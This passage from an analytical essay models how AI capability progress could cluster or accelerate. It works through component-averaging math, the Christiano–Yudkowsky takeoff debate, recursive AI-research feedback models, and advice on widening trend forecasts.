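Normal progress in AI is fast, which makes clusters harder to see. Suppose researchers find three training improvements in one week, each a 1.4-fold compute-equivalent gain, for a combined gain of 2.7-fold. At Ho's recent best guess for software progress, a factor of ten a year, that equals about five months of progress. At the older estimate, in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, it would equal almost a year.

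### Averaging over many components

Suppose an AI system's ability is the simple average of several components, such as its training data and the rule for updating its weights. Each year, each component has an independent 20% chance of improving by 10 points and otherwise stays the same. The system then gains 2 points a year on average. With one component, the standard deviation of the yearly gain is 4 points, twice the average gain. With *n* components, it is 4/√*n* points.

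| Components | Average yearly gain | Standard deviation | Chance of no progress in a year | Chance of at least twice the average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 points | 4 points | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 2 points | 2 points | 41% | 18% |
| 100 | 2 points | 0.4 points | almost zero | under 0.001% |

The yearly gain typically varies by as much as its average when there are four components, but by only a fifth of its average when there are 100, although each component still improves in sudden jumps.

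This smoothing depends on the components having equal weights. If one of the 100 components accounts for half of the total and the other 99 share the rest, the system fluctuates about as much as one with four equal components. Progress in language models may be similarly concentrated. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that one change of architecture accounted for 72% of the doublings in training efficiency.

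Smooth overall progress also depends on components improving independently. If the yearly gains of every pair of components have a correlation of just 0.1, a system with 100 components fluctuates like one with about nine independent components, and adding more components can never raise that number above ten. Both a cascade and a common cause would create such correlations. For example, a better coding agent could help researchers improve every component in the same year.

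Components can also be linked through their design. McNerney and colleagues, in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009; journal version 2011), modelled a product as a set of components, each with its own cost. A designer picks a component and tries a new version, which also changes the components that depend on it. The designer keeps the change only if the product as a whole improves. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) explains the links between components as the influence of one component on the design of others.

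In this model, the average cost after *t* attempts is proportional to

*t*^(−1/(*d*\**γ*))

where *γ* is how hard a single component is to improve and *d*\* is the complexity of the design, roughly the number of components that have to change together at the worst bottleneck. With *γ* = 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts if *d*\* is 1, eight times as many if it is 3, and 1,024 times as many if it is 10.

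Links between components make progress more erratic as well as slower. McNerney and colleagues found that the variation in progress depends on the number of critical bottlenecks, which is usually smaller than the number of components. A design with 100 parts and four bottlenecks might therefore progress about as unevenly as a much simpler product. They modeled the cost of manufactured goods, so applying their model to AI would require knowing which parts of a training method hold back which others.

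### Whether competition removes the jumps

Christiano's main case for gradual progress is that people compete to make valuable improvements. In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he argued that large jumps happen mostly in areas that few people have worked on. As a technology becomes more important, more people look for improvements and make the easy ones before they can accumulate. He estimated that AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend in computer Go, but thought this was possible because so little money had gone into Go before. He expected far more investment in AI before it became powerful enough to transform the economy.

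Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares a fast takeoff to a sudden jump in sales at a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. Once it hires salespeople, sales rise from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would not have left such an easy improvement unused for years. Christiano therefore predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

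Yudkowsky replied that real industries miss valuable opportunities, and that a nearly complete version of a technology can be almost worthless. He pointed out that nobody had launched a currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and attracted 10% of its transactions. A self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations has little economic value if it still needs a driver for the rest. Competitors have little reason to build such intermediate versions, so competition does not make progress gradual in these cases.

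He also doubted that people could learn much about AI's effects from a smooth measure of it. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely, although the rate of growth is the same.

Christiano's argument works better against easy improvements that have been available for some time than against a cascade, in which an improvement has only just become easy. In the earlier example, a team waits 100 weeks for its first discovery and five weeks for each of the next four. If twenty independent teams share their results, each wait becomes about twenty times shorter. The first discovery takes about five weeks and each of the others takes about two days, so the cluster remains. But the whole sequence now takes only about six weeks, so someone looking at yearly figures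 might see steady progress.

Results since 2021 give some support to both men. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose rapidly while several rich companies were competing hard, which counts somewhat against the view that competition prevents jumps. Broader measures, such as Epoch AI's index, have been much smoother, as Christiano would expect.

The two also bet on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which Yudkowsky gave somewhat higher odds. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard that July. The result slightly favours Yudkowsky, but the bet was about how fast AI would improve at mathematics, and fast progress can be smooth.

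### When discoveries increase search effort

All the calculations so far assume a fixed amount of research. If AI systems do the research, better AI also means more search effort. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) trace many researchers' expectations of unprecedented change to this feedback loop. They interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025.

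Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that such a loop would amplify small differences in how hard improvements are to find. A simple model in Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, shows how this could happen. It starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Each later doubling of efficiency needs more papers than the one before.

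| Papers needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time taken by the first three doublings | Returns to research (*r*) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times as many | 2, 3 and 4.5 months | 0.6 | Progress slows |
| 2 times as many | 2, 2 and 2 months | 1 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 times as many | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months | 1.7 | Progress accelerates |

*r* is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty. In the last row, efficiency doubles so fast that it would become infinite after eight months, though in reality some limit would stop this growth earlier.

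Suppose two laboratories both follow the last row, but one gets stuck on the third doubling, which takes four times as many papers as expected. After seven and a half months, the first laboratory has doubled its efficiency nine times and the other only twice, so the first is 128 times as efficient. If each laboratory had instead had a single human writing one paper a month, both would have doubled their efficiency twice by then, and the gap would never exceed fourfold.

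So Yudkowsky's claim holds in this model, at least for an early obstacle. If the same obstacle came at the tenth doubling, it would delay the laboratory by only about two weeks, because the laboratory would have 512 researchers by then.

Christiano accepted that AI would speed up AI research but expected this to happen gradually, since an AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before one that is excellent at it. He thought AI would take over from people when it was making progress about as fast as they were. Doublings that had each taken a year might then take six months, then three. Yudkowsky answered that the mediocre AI might come only a month before the excellent one. A tiny change in the strength of a feedback loop can greatly change its behavior, as it did when the uranium pile passed *k* = 1.

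### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

The main force against this loop is that researchers find the easiest ideas first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Even so, *r* for chips was well above the threshold of 1. Over about four decades, density doubled roughly 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. Eth and Davidson cite similar figures for computing power per dollar, about seven doublings for hardware in general and five for graphics chips.

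Estimates for software are lower and less certain. The central estimates of *r* that Eth and Davidson take from Epoch AI are 3.5 for solvers of logic problems, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.1 for linear programming and 0.8 for chess. The image recognition figure could be from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson put *r* for AI software at about 1 to 4 after allowing for improvements these figures miss.

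They then reduced this to between 0.5 and 2, because the past estimates come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year. With a fixed number of chips, a large population of AI researchers might have to wait for experiments to finish. The revised range includes both slowing and accelerating progress, so we cannot tell from these data which to expect.

But more than one loop could be at work. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled several research sectors that help one another, and an economy whose growth pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these loops exceeds the rate at which ideas get harder to find. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years, so again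 the model must stop applying before then.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* roughly estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration: about 50% for better software alone, 65% for better chip technology alone, and 80% for making more chips. The two loops with higher odds involve factories, which take longer to build than software.

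### What the smooth models leave out

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also published by Forethought, examined how much these conclusions depend on the mathematics. Many of the models start from a formula in economics. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *L* is the amount of research labour, then

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *δ* is a constant, *λ* allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, *L* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), so progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, which is the same condition as *r* being greater than 1.

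The formula treats improvement as continuous, but a better AI cannot help to design its successor until somebody has trained it. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the *generation time*. If it cannot fall below some minimum, even extremely fast growth never becomes infinite at a finite date. For that to happen, the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough, as when the first generation takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, for a total of four years. Ord thinks the generation time is unlikely to keep shrinking like this for long. He considers it plausible that progress will accelerate for a while, settle at a faster exponential rate and eventually level off.

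Nearly all these models use a single average for how hard improvements are to find. Eth and Davidson state that their argument doesn't need sudden jumps, and an uneven search wouldn't necessarily overturn it. Ord shows that small random deviations usually don't change whether growth eventually explodes, as long as progress never stops completely, because faster growth in one stretch can make up for slow growth in another.

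Uneven difficulty would make *r* much harder to measure. Researchers who estimate it over a few years might be looking at an unusually easy or hard part of the search space. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion.

Small errors matter when *r* is close to 1. Suppose a forecaster thinks each doubling in Eth and Davidson's model needs twice as many papers as the last, but the true figure could be 1.9 or 2.1. After 25 months, efficiency would have doubled 19 times if the figure were 1.9 and nine times if it were 2.1. With one human writing a paper a month, it would have doubled three times in either case.

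The generation time could also turn a run of small discoveries into one jump. If training a new model takes four months, anything researchers find in that time has to wait for the next model. As discovery speeds up, each generation would include more improvements, and capabilities could rise in larger steps even if the discoveries were evenly spaced.

### How close AI is to doing the research

AI already does part of this work, but it is much better at some tasks than others. In METR's tests, described earlier, models kept improving quickly at coding but remained weaker at work that needs judgement.

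An invented example shows how much the weaker area could slow research. Suppose that people divide their time equally between coding and judgement tasks, and that agents succeed at 80% of the coding tasks but only 25% of the judgement tasks. Suppose also that each success saves all the time a person would have spent, and that failures add no work. People would still have to do about 48% of the work, so research would go about 2.1 times as fast as without agents. If agents became perfect at coding, it would go 2.7 times as fast. If they instead became as good at judgement tasks as they were at coding, it would go five times as fast.

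Automating the last few tasks would have an even larger effect. Research can go at most ten times as fast as without AI when people do 10% of the work, and at most 100 times as fast when they do 1%. Because of this threshold effect, smooth progress by the agents could produce a jump in the speed of research. Waiting for experiments would reduce the jump, perhaps by a lot.

Lermen (2026) cites two forecasts from people at leading AI companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted a fully automated research system by 2028. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen cautions that these statements come from companies with a commercial interest.

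The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described an even faster course in its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows before the year ends.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. In their view, people and organisations adopt new methods slowly, even when the methods improve quickly.

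Both could be partly right, since research might speed up greatly inside a few companies long before most organisations change how they work. How much research speeds up depends heavily on whether agents catch up on the tasks they do worst. If they do so over the next year, there will be much less reason to expect those tasks to slow the rest of the research.

### Widening a trend forecast

Clustering by itself is no reason to expect faster progress on average. It is a reason to allow for more very slow years and more very fast ones. Suppose that a forecaster expects 12 advances in the coming year, each worth a month of normal progress. If each advance directly leads to half of another on average, and the follow-ups come quickly, the forecast should look like this:

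| | Independent advances | Clustered advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 12 | 12 |
| Median | 12 | 11 |
| Range with about 80% probability | 8 to 17 | 4 to 21 |
| Chance of 24 or more | 0.2% | 7% |

The range is about twice as wide, and the chance of a year with at least double the usual progress is more than 40 times as high. The typical year is slightly slower than average because a few very fast years raise the average. A slow year should therefore change the forecast less than it would if advances were independent.

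A forecaster would not know how strongly advances depend on one another. The best guide is to make the same forecast for earlier years, using only the data available at the time, and count how often the results fell outside the forecast range. This also captures the effects of changes in funding and computing power, which widen the range too. The check should use the same measure as the forecast, because a score on one test probably needs a much wider range than a broad index, which averages many abilities.

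The accuracy of longer forecasts depends on whether fast and slow periods last. If each year is independent, good and bad years partly cancel out, and the error relative to total progress is half as large over four years as over one. A lasting change of pace, such as the one Epoch AI found in 2024, does not cancel out. Such a change can also delay a milestone by more than it can bring it forward. A milestone two years away at the current pace would arrive one year early if the pace doubled, but two years late if it halved.

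Once AI does most of the research, a forecaster should work out separate scenarios and give each a probability, because averaging the assumptions first can hide both outcomes. In Eth and Davidson's model, suppose it is equally likely that each doubling needs 1.5 or 2.5 times as many papers as the last. The average, 2, implies steady growth and a 16-fold gain after eight months. But at 2.5 the gain by then is only eightfold, and at 1.5 the model's gain has already passed any finite value.
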